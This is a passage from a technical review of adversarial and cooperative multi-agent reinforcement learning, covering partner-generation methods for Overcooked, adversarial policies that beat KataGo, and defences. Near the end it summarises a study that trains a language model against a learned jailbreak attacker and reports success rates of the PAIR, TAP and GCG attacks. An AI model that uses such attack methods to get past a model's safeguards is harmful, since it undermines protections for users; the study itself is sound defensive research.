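Wang and colleagues did not draw the hardest partners more often, because they wanted to avoid regret stagnation, where training concentrates on partners with whom no improvement is possible.

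One test for sabotage used a game of up to five steps in which two players each choose H, T or S. They can cooperate in two ways using H and T, but if either plays S, the game ends with a one-point penalty. When regret was measured only from the start of the game and there was no competence bonus, the last partner generated would almost certainly play S in over a third of the game's 341 states. ROTATE's partner would almost never play S. Adding only the bonus, with $\lambda = 5$, was not enough, as the average probability of S was 0.21. Measuring regret from every state with $\lambda_1 = 3$ brought that probability to zero, even with $\lambda_2 = 0$.

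### Two definitions of sabotage

Lauffer and colleagues define self-sabotage as irrational behaviour that an optimisation objective causes, and exclude it by requiring the partner to be a best response to some policy. Wang and colleagues say that an objective encourages sabotage if a partner can score higher by becoming incompetent in states it reaches with the learner. Their test is whether anybody could still earn a good return from those states. Two partners from the door game show that neither condition implies the other:

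| partner | best response to some policy? | good return possible from every state the learner reaches? |
|---|---|---|
| goes right after red, drops the table after blue | yes, to one that shows red and goes right | no, at most −1 after blue |
| always blocks the right-hand door | no, going left always earns more | yes, 0.9 |

The best-response condition doesn't constrain what a partner does in situations that $\pi'$ avoids, so the card-reading partner satisfies it. The condition also fails to rule out sabotage in games that either player can wreck alone. In the game with H, T and S, a partner that always plays S is a best response to another player that always plays S, since nothing the partner does would change the outcome. Rational Policy Gradient is stricter in practice than its definition, because the manipulator could teach the partner to drop the table after blue only by showing blue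 and somehow making the drop rewarding.

The competence condition has the opposite gap. It accepts a partner that is needlessly awkward, provided the best available return stays above the threshold.

Both groups apply the word "sabotage" to a partner's objective rather than its behaviour, because the same behaviour can have different causes. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot cook that stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. It might have learned this from a safety rule or because stopping increased the learner's regret, but it blocks the kitchen either way.

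### ROTATE with unfamiliar partners

Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods in a food-gathering game and five Overcooked kitchens. Each task had 9 to 13 held-out partners, which came from ordinary self-play, from a form of adversarial diversity called BRDiv, or from hand-coding. All methods had the same number of training steps except fictitious co-play, which trains the learner with saved checkpoints from many self-play runs. Minimax Return uses ROTATE's loop with partners that simply minimise the learner's return.

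In each cell, the first number is the average return (for food gathering, the percentage of food eaten). The second is the score with the worst held-out partner, as a fraction of the best known return with that partner. All figures are averages over six runs.

| | ROTATE | CoMeDi | fictitious co-play | PAIRED | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| food gathering | 89.5 / 0.79 | 85.8 / 0.78 | 77.9 / 0.62 | 63.8 / 0.53 | 19.0 / 0.15 |
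| Cramped Room | 175.1 / 0.34 | 145.2 / 0.27 | 129.0 / 0.25 | 85.8 / 0.27 | 107.9 / 0.28 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 / 0.56 | 168.3 / 0.37 | 181.6 / 0.40 | 186.2 / 0.40 | 258.6 / 0.64 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 / 0.39 | 71.7 / 0.24 | 72.1 / 0.30 | 75.3 / 0.38 | 64.6 / 0.31 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 / 0.42 | 111.6 / 0.28 | 78.3 / 0.22 | 101.6 / 0.33 | 77.9 / 0.26 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 / 0.47 | 103.5 / 0.42 | 83.1 / 0.37 | 50.5 / 0.26 | 36.3 / 0.16 |

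ROTATE had the highest average on five of the six tasks, while BRDiv and COLE never came first or second. ROTATE's lead over CoMeDi was large in Cramped Room but small in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. In the five kitchens, ROTATE reached only 34% to 56% of the possible return with its hardest partner.

Minimax Return was the best method in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has a separate area with everything needed to make soup. A hostile partner can't stop the learner from working alone there, so training with one teaches it to be self-sufficient. The method came last in food gathering and Forced Coordination, where nobody can score alone. Hostile partners may also help in other games. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) randomly turned players into adversaries in a small four-player version of Hanabi, and the resulting agents'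 scores dropped less in cross-play than those of ordinarily trained agents.

With partners that imitate human play, ROTATE had the highest average in two of the five kitchens, and no method was clearly better in the other three. CoMeDi did about as well as ROTATE in four kitchens, but in Asymmetric Advantages it reached only 0.43 of the partner's self-play score, compared with 0.70 for ROTATE.

The case for measuring regret from every state is weaker on the benchmarks than in the small sabotage game. Measuring regret only from the start, without a bonus, gave worse results than ROTATE on every task except Asymmetric Advantages. But adding the competence bonus to this simpler version narrowed the gap on four tasks, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the bonus was enough to reduce sabotage on those tasks. Removing the buffer also lowered the score on every task except Asymmetric Advantages.

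Larger competence weights made the training partners more cooperative and raised the learner's score with them. But in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, intermediate weights gave the best results with held-out partners. The weights therefore need tuning for each task.

To look for handshakes, the researchers made each partner's best response choose some of its moves at random. If cooperation depended on one exact move, making 10% of moves random should spoil up to a tenth of the games. In Counter Circuit, the average return fell only from 140.6 to 140.4, and in food gathering it didn't fall. The food-gathering test left out two of the 30 partners, which had stopped doing anything. Their inactivity shows that training can fail to produce the competence that the bounds should ensure.

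Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory shows partners will be competent but doesn't show that competent partners make a better learner. Training each partner and best response from scratch takes a lot of computation and can distort the regret estimates. They checked five partners in Counter Circuit by training new best responses for twice as long. The new returns were only 0.9 points higher on average, but individual results ranged from 29 points lower to 23 points higher. In Asymmetric Advantages, estimated regret stayed below zero after the eighth round. True regret can't be negative, and the researchers attribute the error partly to best responses that hadn't trained for long enough. They leave open how the learner should train on a growing set of partners. Choosing the hardest ones more often might improve its worst results, but it could also bring back cycling and forgetting.

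## Restricting the search to plausible partners

Rational Policy Gradient and ROTATE train every weight of a partner's network and rely on the objective to keep the partner cooperative. A designer can instead limit which partners the generator can produce. The fixed pool of Villin and colleagues is the strictest limit, since it allows no new partners. A generative model trained on recordings of competent play is less strict, because it produces new partners that resemble the recorded agents.

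### Learning a space of partners

GAMMA (2024) trains a learner with partners drawn at random from such a model. GOAT (Generative Online Adversarial Training), by Chaudhary and colleagues, uses the same kind of model but has an adversary choose the partners.

The model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data into short lists of numbers and to rebuild the data from them. The encoder reads a recording $\tau$ of an agent's play and outputs a probability distribution $q(z \mid \tau)$ over latent vectors $z$. The decoder takes a vector drawn from that distribution, together with the game so far, and predicts the agent's next action. Training maximises

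$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\right] - \beta\, D\big(q(z \mid \tau),\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the encoder's output close to a standard normal distribution, a bell curve around zero in each dimension, with $D$ measuring the distance. Without the second term, the encoder could scatter the recordings widely, and a vector from the gaps between them might decode into nonsense. The term helps fill these gaps, so almost any vector drawn from the bell curve should decode into a sensible player. A larger $\beta$ fills the gaps better but makes the copies less exact.

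Chaudhary and colleagues recorded 100,000 games of Overcooked, divided evenly among the pairs of agents in a simulated population. They built the population with a method called maximum entropy population (MEP), which rewards agents for playing well and for behaving differently from one another. Each latent vector has 16 numbers.

### An adversary that only chooses the vector

In the Overcooked loop described earlier, the decoder stays frozen, and a small adversary network picks one latent vector per episode to produce high regret, estimated as self-play return minus cross-play return. The adversary can't change the decoder's weights, so it can't train a partner to use a secret handshake if the recorded agents had none.

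Even with the decoder frozen, a vector far outside the standard normal distribution could decode into anything. GOAT therefore penalises the adversary for straying from that distribution and puts hard bounds on its output. The adversary's chosen vectors were spread out early in training, then gathered in one region and later moved to others. Chaudhary and colleagues presume that each move came when the learner had adapted.

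The GOAT paper also tested an adversary that used the same frozen decoder but only minimised the learner's return. It stayed mostly in one region of the latent space, where partners scored badly, including one that stood still in a corner. When paired with an imitation of human play, the resulting learner did worse than GOAT's. A model of cooperative play can therefore still produce useless partners. Many of the recorded pairs had presumably never trained together, so the data may have included cooks who were stuck.

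The regret reward steers the adversary away from the motionless partner because that partner scores nothing with its own copy, but the regret estimate can also hide a weakness in the learner. Suppose the learner scores 40 points beside a motionless partner, and a best response would score 100 by cooking alone more efficiently. The true regret is 60, but self-play minus cross-play gives $0 - 40 = -40$. GOAT's adversary therefore gets no reward for proposing this partner, and the learner may never practise working alone. The success of return-minimising partners in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen showed that this skill can matter.

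### GOAT's results with people

Chaudhary and colleagues recruited 40 people online. Each person played one game with each of six agents: GOAT, GAMMA, MEP, CoMeDi, fictitious co-play and an agent trained with an imitation of human play. The study used two kitchens, Counter Circuit and the more complex Multi-Strategy Counter, where cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes.

In Counter Circuit, GOAT's scores did not differ significantly from GAMMA's ($p = 0.35$) or MEP's ($p = 1.0$). The MEP agent trained directly with a simulated population, so neither the generative model nor the adversary produced a measurable gain there. Chaudhary and colleagues believe all three agents were close to the best possible score. In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA. This comparison is the most informative because both methods used a generative model trained on MEP agents and differed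 mainly in how they chose partners from it.

The published p-values overstate how certain this result is. The p-value for GOAT against CoMeDi in Multi-Strategy Counter is about $10^{-180}$, but each agent played at most 40 games, and a t-test on 40 noisy scores could hardly give a value that small. The calculation may have treated smaller units, such as time steps, as independent observations. The p-value for GOAT against GAMMA, about $10^{-16}$, probably has the same problem. A 38% gain is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment should be repeated with more players.

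### Partners made from the learner itself

GOAT needs a trained population before it can start. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, avoid this by building each partner from the learner's current policy $\pi$ and a random policy $\pi_r$:

$$\pi_p = \epsilon\, \pi_r + (1 - \epsilon)\, \pi$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the partner is a copy of the learner, and at $\epsilon = 1$ it acts at random. An earlier method, E3T, used the same formula with an $\epsilon$ that its designers set by hand for each kitchen. Unsupervised Partner Design (UPD) adjusts the mixture during training:

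1. The generator creates 8,192 partners, drawing $\epsilon$ evenly between 0 and 1 for each. It gives some of the random policies a lasting preference for certain actions, such as moving left or standing still.
2. The learner plays ten games with each partner, and the algorithm computes the variance of the returns.
3. The algorithm keeps the 512 partners with the highest variance.
4. The learner trains with those partners for four rounds, after which the generator starts again.

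The variance of returns is a version of the learnability score that Rutherford and colleagues used for levels. If every game ends with a return of either 0 or $R$, and the learner succeeds with probability $q$, the variance is $R^2 q(1-q)$, which is learnability multiplied by $R^2$. It has the same weakness as learnability, because a partner's random moves can make returns vary even when the learner has nothing left to learn.

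None of these partners tries to sabotage the game, because neither half of the mixture aims to lower the score. But the generator can still produce hopeless partners. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues instead chose the partners with the lowest average return, the selection drifted towards $\epsilon = 1$ and learning stagnated.

Selecting partners by variance favoured near-copies of the learner in kitchens that require close coordination, and more random partners in kitchens where cooks can work independently. The selected partners also tended to prefer one direction early in training and the opposite direction later. Ruhdorfer and colleagues suspect that the switch raises variance by violating the learner's expectations.

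### UPD with unseen partners and people

Each kitchen had four to nine test partners: agents trained by BRDiv to be competent but mutually incompatible, planners modelled on people, hand-written specialists, and agents that moved at random or not at all. The table gives average returns over six training runs.

| | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Forced Coordination | average |
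|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| self-play | 64.0 | 64.4 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 33.4 | 40.4 |
| fictitious co-play | 44.2 | 68.6 | 48.2 | 14.4 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| MEP | 100.5 | 136.2 | 40.3 | 12.7 | 48.8 | 67.8 |
| E3T | 101.3 | 127.9 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 41.3 | 76.8 |
| UPD, partners not selected | 106.9 | 164.0 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 45.7 | 90.0 |
| UPD | 108.1 | 181.4 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 48.7 | 94.4 |

UPD had the best average, even though fictitious co-play and MEP could train for twice as many steps. Most of its advantage over E3T came from varying the partners. Selecting them by variance added only 4.4 points, less than the variation between runs. Noisy scores may partly explain this small gain. If returns follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from ten games per partner is typically off by almost half, so some partners make the top 512 by luck.

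The test also suited UPD because UPD's generator regularly produces partners that act almost at random or strongly prefer standing still, much like the weakest test partners. Results with the BRDiv agents and planners are better evidence of transfer, and UPD scored highest with most types of partner.

In a study with 12 people and 144 games, UPD earned significantly higher returns than self-play, MEP and E3T. Participants also found it more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating. The study was small and did not test GAMMA or GOAT. MEP and E3T ranked differently with people than with artificial partners, so Ruhdorfer and colleagues warn against relying on artificial partners alone. The 2026 version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* also reports strong results in a food-gathering game.

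An extension of UPD selects partners and randomly generated kitchens in pairs, as MAESTRO does with opponents and environments. In three held-out kitchens it averaged 58.9, compared with 49.9 for random pairs. Because some kitchens allow much higher returns than others, the extension scores each pair by the variance of the return divided by the square of the average return. If the return is always 0 or $R$ and the learner succeeds with probability $q$, this score is $(1-q)/q$, which is 1 when the learner succeeds half the time and 9 when it succeeds one time in ten. The division therefore makes the method favour pairs with which the learner nearly always fails, instead of pairs of medium difficulty.

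### Recognising the partner during play

GAMMA, GOAT and UPD train one learner to cope with the whole range of partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, which also uses the generative model during play to identify the learner's type of partner. TALENTS trains a variational autoencoder on games between simulated agents and sorts the latent vectors into clusters (eleven in one kitchen). The learner then trains with partners generated from each cluster and receives the cluster's label as an input, so it can learn a separate response to each.

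With a new partner, nobody supplies the label. TALENTS gives each of the $K$ clusters a weight $w_c$ and has each predict the partner's next action. The loss $\ell_c$ is high if cluster $c$ gave a low probability to the action that the partner actually took. After every step, the weights change in two stages:

$$\tilde{w}_c = \frac{w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\eta \ell_j}}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

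The first stage of the fixed-share algorithm gives more weight to clusters that predict well. The second returns a little weight to every cluster. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and eleven clusters, no weight falls below 3.6%, so a cluster that predicted badly at first can recover quickly if the partner changes strategy. In tests that swapped the partner halfway through an episode, a version without the second stage failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

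The main tests used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits. The 12 held-out partners had trained with extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs, such as washing plates. Each cell gives the average scores of learners that started from three training populations: fictitious co-play, MEP, and agents with job preferences like those of the held-out partners.

| | TALENTS | GAMMA | trained directly with the population |
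|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 710 / 721 / 842 | 617 / 682 / 574 | 427 / 437 / 470 |
| Hallway | 636 / 641 / 643 | 538 / 575 / 513 | 366 / 440 / 454 |
| Ring | 596 / 568 / 648 | 395 / 369 / 388 | 289 / 336 / 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 34 / 37 / 57 | 38 / 32 / 48 | 56 / 50 / 79 |

TALENTS led in three kitchens, but in Forced Coordination both methods with generated partners did worse than direct training with any of the three populations. The researchers attribute this to many generated partners being ineffective, so the learner, which can't score alone in that kitchen, rarely earned a reward. TALENTS made this worse by choosing clusters with low returns more often. As with GOAT's return-minimising adversary, restricting partners to those a model can generate did not make it safe to concentrate on the hardest ones. UPD scored only about the same as MEP and fictitious co-play in Forced Coordination.

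In a preliminary comparison, TALENTS scored 606, E3T 549 and GAMMA 374, averaged over kitchens. E3T, which trains with a simple mixture of the learner and random moves, scored well above GAMMA, which trains with a learned model of partners. E3T also predicts its partner's actions during play, so its lead over GAMMA may come as much from adaptation as from its training partners.

The researchers recruited 119 people to play with TALENTS, GAMMA and a learner trained directly with the population. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both. The researchers removed inactive players, and the degrees of freedom suggest that about 86 people remained in the score analysis. Participants rated TALENTS higher for trust and fluency than the directly trained learner, but the paper reports no such difference between TALENTS and GAMMA.

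### Partners outside the model's range

The main objection to all these methods is that the learner may be robust only to partners that its generator can represent. In one of their own demonstrations, Chaudhary and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on four policies for a one-step game in which two players share a payoff. Moving through the latent space switched between the four policies' solutions and produced no others. This restriction excludes sabotage, but also any convention that the recorded agents never discovered.

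The recordings usually come from trained populations, as *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) notes, so a model can inherit a population's gaps. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) raises the broader objection that such training needs a generative model, demonstrations or partner policies in advance. UPD needs none of these, but its partners are only noisier or more biased versions of the learner. If the learner always makes onion soup, UPD is unlikely to produce a competent partner that always makes tomato soup. Ruhdorfer and colleagues acknowledge that UPD mainly varies competence and simple action preferences, and suggest adding latent vectors to vary partners' goals.

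The TALENTS paper acknowledges that its method can truly generalise only to teammates who behave like those in its data, but reports that it worked well with people despite training on no human data. The GOAT study supports the same point. These results are evidence of transfer beyond the simulated population, but they cover only a few kitchens in one game, where there may be so few sensible ways to divide the work that simulated agents find most of them.

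TALENTS also argues for a theoretical guarantee that, with a truly novel partner, the learner does no worse than the best reply to the most similar strategy seen in training. But the fixed-share theorem limits only the error in predicting the partner's actions. It doesn't guarantee a minimum team score, because two partners can act alike most of the time and still need very different replies at a critical moment.

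The table of TALENTS results gives a rough test of how much the range matters, because only the third population resembled the test partners. In Ring, direct training scored 640 with that population and 336 with the better of the other two. TALENTS gained less from the match, between almost nothing in Hallway and 17% in Open, although its score in Forced Coordination rose by about half. GAMMA did worse with the matching population in Open and Hallway. Coverage therefore matters, though it doesn't always help, and a learner that adapts during play seems to depend on it less in most kitchens.

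A designer can also widen the range by changing how the generator represents partners. *PopGen* (2026) represents them as executable programs, which run with little extra computation and need no learned decoder. It samples a partner more often when the learner does badly with it. Sampling this way carries less risk than in UPD because the set of programs is fixed, but the learner still meets only the strategies in that set.

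None of the studies of GOAT, UPD and TALENTS searched outside the generator's range for competent partners that would defeat the finished learner. Lauffer and colleagues' rational partners would suit such a search, since they can invent new conventions but have to learn from cooperative play.

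## Robustness against newly trained adversaries

The hardest test of a trained agent is to freeze it and train a new adversary solely to beat it. The adversary usually has gray-box access, meaning it can query the agent's network on any position but not read the weights. The test measures the adversary's win rate and how much training it needed.

Most learners will lose to an opponent that has trained for much longer. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness as the least compute needed to train an adversary to a given win rate, provided the adversary uses no more compute per move than the learner. For a win rate of 50% in a symmetric game, this can't exceed the compute used to train the learner, because a second copy trained the same way would win half the time. An adversary that wins after training with a small fraction of that compute has probably found a specific weakness.

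An agent's success against its training opponents poorly predicts how it will perform against a newly trained adversary. During training the agent could keep adapting to its opponents, but in the test the adversary adapts to an agent that has stopped learning. A successful attack reveals a weakness in the agent, but a failed attack may only mean that the adversary stopped training too early.

### Larger populations in two small games

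Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested whether training a learner against more opponents makes it harder for a new adversary to beat. Their learner trained against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Each opponent trained for 25 million steps, as long as the learner did, so the total training was $n+1$ times the learner's own. RAP instead divides a fixed amount of training among its adversaries. Czempin and Gleave then froze each learner and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps.

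One game was a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, where an attack counts as successful once the adversary's average return rises above zero. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat learners trained by self-play. They generally needed more steps when the learner had trained against a larger population of opponents, though the results were noisy and the gains shrank as the population grew. With 80 opponents, the adversary needed almost twice as many steps as against self-play, but training the learner took a total of 81 times its own 25 million steps.

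The ranking also depends on how long the adversaries train. Adversaries trained against the population-trained learners kept improving, while those trained against the self-play learners got worse on average after about 20 million steps, so self-play looked more robust late in the attack. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against the self-play learners was unstable. A real attacker could keep the best earlier version of its adversary, so the number of steps to the first success is the more useful measure.

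The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only one player knows which is the real target. The standard attack failed in the original game. The researchers then let the players send each other one of 50 meaningless symbols at each step. An ideal player would ignore the symbols, but once they were added, the adversary earned almost twice as much as an ordinary opponent. Training against two opponents removed most of this advantage, and training against 16 worked no better.

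Robustness rose with population size in only one of the two games. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many distinct strategies a game allows, and Simple Push allows few. The weakness may also have been unusually easy to remove, since the learner only had to ignore the symbols.

### How a weak Go player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and try to surround more territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. KataGo's strength depends on the amount of search per move, which is counted in visits. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for a 2023 network.

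In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. Each adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then versions with more search.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues added a hard-coded rule against such passes, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it learned a completely different strategy.

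This second adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo searched ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later estimated 10%.

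The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The results therefore form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The weakness is unlikely to be a quirk of one network's weights. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

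KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50% more training. It won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

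### Three defences for Go programs

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: more training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network. The table shows how each performed against new adversaries. The last column compares the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train the network it attacked.

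| network under attack | adversary | visits per move | adversary's win rate | adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | new ring attack | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% | 9% |
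| after nine rounds of defence | adversary from the last round | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% | 26% |
| after nine rounds of defence | separately trained adversary 1 | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% | 5% |
| after nine rounds of defence | separately trained adversary 2 | 512 / 4,096 | 91% / 5% | 9% |
| vision transformer | new ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Hand-built positions.** By December 2023 KataGo had received more than twice as much training on these positions as it had by May 2023, but new adversaries still beat it. One used an unrelated trick, the gift attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data. By May 2024 the win rate of the ring attack had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and that of the gift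 attack from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary that won 75% of games against the May 2024 network. They started from the 2023 adversary and trained it for 293 more GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off, and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Only 18% of KataGo's games during this training were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general skill. Each new version beat nearly all the adversaries from earlier rounds when it used at least moderate search. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, nevertheless concludes that this robustness "does not transfer to unseen adversaries". The ninth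 adversary won 42% of games even when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits.

The researchers also trained two adversaries that had never played against the intermediate versions. Both won most games at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096, so the nine rounds gave some protection when KataGo searched deeply. The undefended KataGo of 2022 beat the final version in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds probably also reduced KataGo's ordinary skill somewhat.

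KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Its developer suspected that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch on its own games until it beat professionals in two games out of three. The original adversary, which had never played this network, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

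Convolution is therefore not the cause of the weakness. The 467% in the table is misleading because the transformer had received very little training. The adversary's additional training took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer. The experiment gives little information about how much compute it would take to attack a transformer trained at KataGo's scale.

Tseng and colleagues published these results at the AAAI conference in 2025. They also describe other researchers' hybrid of the two network types, which handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but remained vulnerable. The study did not attack the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024, so its results don't show how today's strongest versions would fare.

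### Why most new attacks were variants of the old one

All nine adversaries from the repeated rounds won by capturing a ring. The rings differed in size and position, and the groups inside them differed in shape. These differences hardly matter to a human player, because the same defence works every time, which is to capture the inner group before the opponent captures the ring. KataGo evidently had not learned this general rule, since each small variation could defeat it again.

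The attacks are similar partly because most adversaries started from an earlier one that already used rings, so the search began close to a known weakness. But one of the two separately trained adversaries started from an early version that did not use rings, and it still learned a ring attack. The gift attack came from the same starting point, so other weaknesses exist too, but ring attacks may be the easiest to find.

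Adversaries also improve unpredictably. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even against deep search. In the repeated rounds, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly against their targets, which made those versions of KataGo look robust, but the ninth adversary beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck on poor strategies, which shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness.

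### Training adversaries that were too weak

Cooperative teams can have the same problem. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) tested teams in StarCraft battles where an attacker takes control of one member. The teams had been trained with four existing defences, each using approximations of such an attacker. Three assumed that any teammate might deviate slightly from its usual behaviour, and the fourth trained separately for each possible rogue member. All four did well against the attackers used in training, but failed when the researchers froze the teams and trained a worst-case adversary against each.

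A stronger adversary will naturally do more damage, so the drop alone is not surprising. The more telling comparison is with the paper's own method, MIR3, which uses no adversaries in training. It changes the reward at each step to

$$r_t - \lambda I(h_t; a_t)$$

where $I(h_t; a_t)$ is the mutual information between what the agents have observed so far and what they do next. This is zero if their actions don't depend on their observations at all. The penalty discourages the agents from reacting more than necessary to one another, so a rogue member has less influence over them.

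MIR3 teams were more robust to worst-case adversaries than the four defended teams in all six StarCraft tasks. In a test with ten real robots that had to gather in one place, MIR3's average reward was 14% higher than the best alternative's. Training took 3% to 17% longer than ordinary training. The penalty needs careful tuning because performance collapsed when $\lambda$ was too large. The researchers also proved that the method raises a lower bound on robustness, but the proof assumes that all histories are equally likely under attack, which they acknowledge may not hold. They expect adversarial training to work better when only a few kinds of attack are possible.

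Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked agents through bystanders, which share the environment but take no part in the contest. In a StarCraft battle with one soldier on each side, this cut the victim's win rate from 100% to 4%. A victim defended with PATROL, a game-theoretic form of adversarial training, won 82% of games under attack, but its win rate fell to 38% after the researchers retrained the attackers and changed their density. This experiment cannot separate the effect of retraining from that of density. PATROL was also designed for contests between two agents, so an attack by a third party violates its assumptions.

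Peng and colleagues also tried simply retraining a victim against the attackers. The victim's win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but its win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%.

Attackers can also adapt to the defence. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a simulated self-driving car and a simulated humanoid robot over eight generations. In generations five and six, the attackers shifted towards targeting the new defence, and some attacks still broke the adapted system. The study included only one run for each robot, too few to show how often this happens.

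An example from language models is more encouraging. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a model together with an attacker that learned to write prompts meant to produce harmful answers. It then tested the finished model with established attack methods that search for prompts. These methods adapt to their target but don't train a new adversary. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Self-RedTeam is another method that trains a model against an attacker.

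| | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| model trained against the learned attacker | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |

The defence was mainly designed to stop attacks that use readable prompts, and it worked best against two of these, PAIR and TAP. It was less effective against GCG, which can produce strings that no person would write. Training against a learned attacker therefore helped against methods that attacker had not used, though much more against some than others.

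### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the learner met too few kinds of opponent. In Laser Tag, larger populations delayed the attack, which supports this. In Go, any fixed attack was easy to defend against, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. They suggest PSRO, whose growing population might discover ring attacks by itself. But their nine rounds already included a series of different ring attacks, and the next variation still won, so more variety of this sort may help only slowly.

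Another explanation is that the training adversaries were too weak. This fits the StarCraft results well. It also fits part of the Go experiment, where the adversaries in several rounds never learned to beat KataGo when it used a lot of search, so KataGo's next round of training had little to correct. Two of the three adversaries KataGo trained against in its last three rounds of defence had this weakness, and Tseng and colleagues doubt how useful such training is.

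In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) argue that retraining against one attacker can overfit to it, and that ordinary adversarial training may never converge. In their version, the attacker learns much faster than the victim, so the victim in effect trains against a near-optimal attacker. They proved that this converges to the most robust policy, and the resulting agents were less exploitable than those from self-play and fictitious play in Kuhn poker and simulated sumo wrestling. The method is hard to apply to Go, where researchers struggle to produce a near-optimal attacker.

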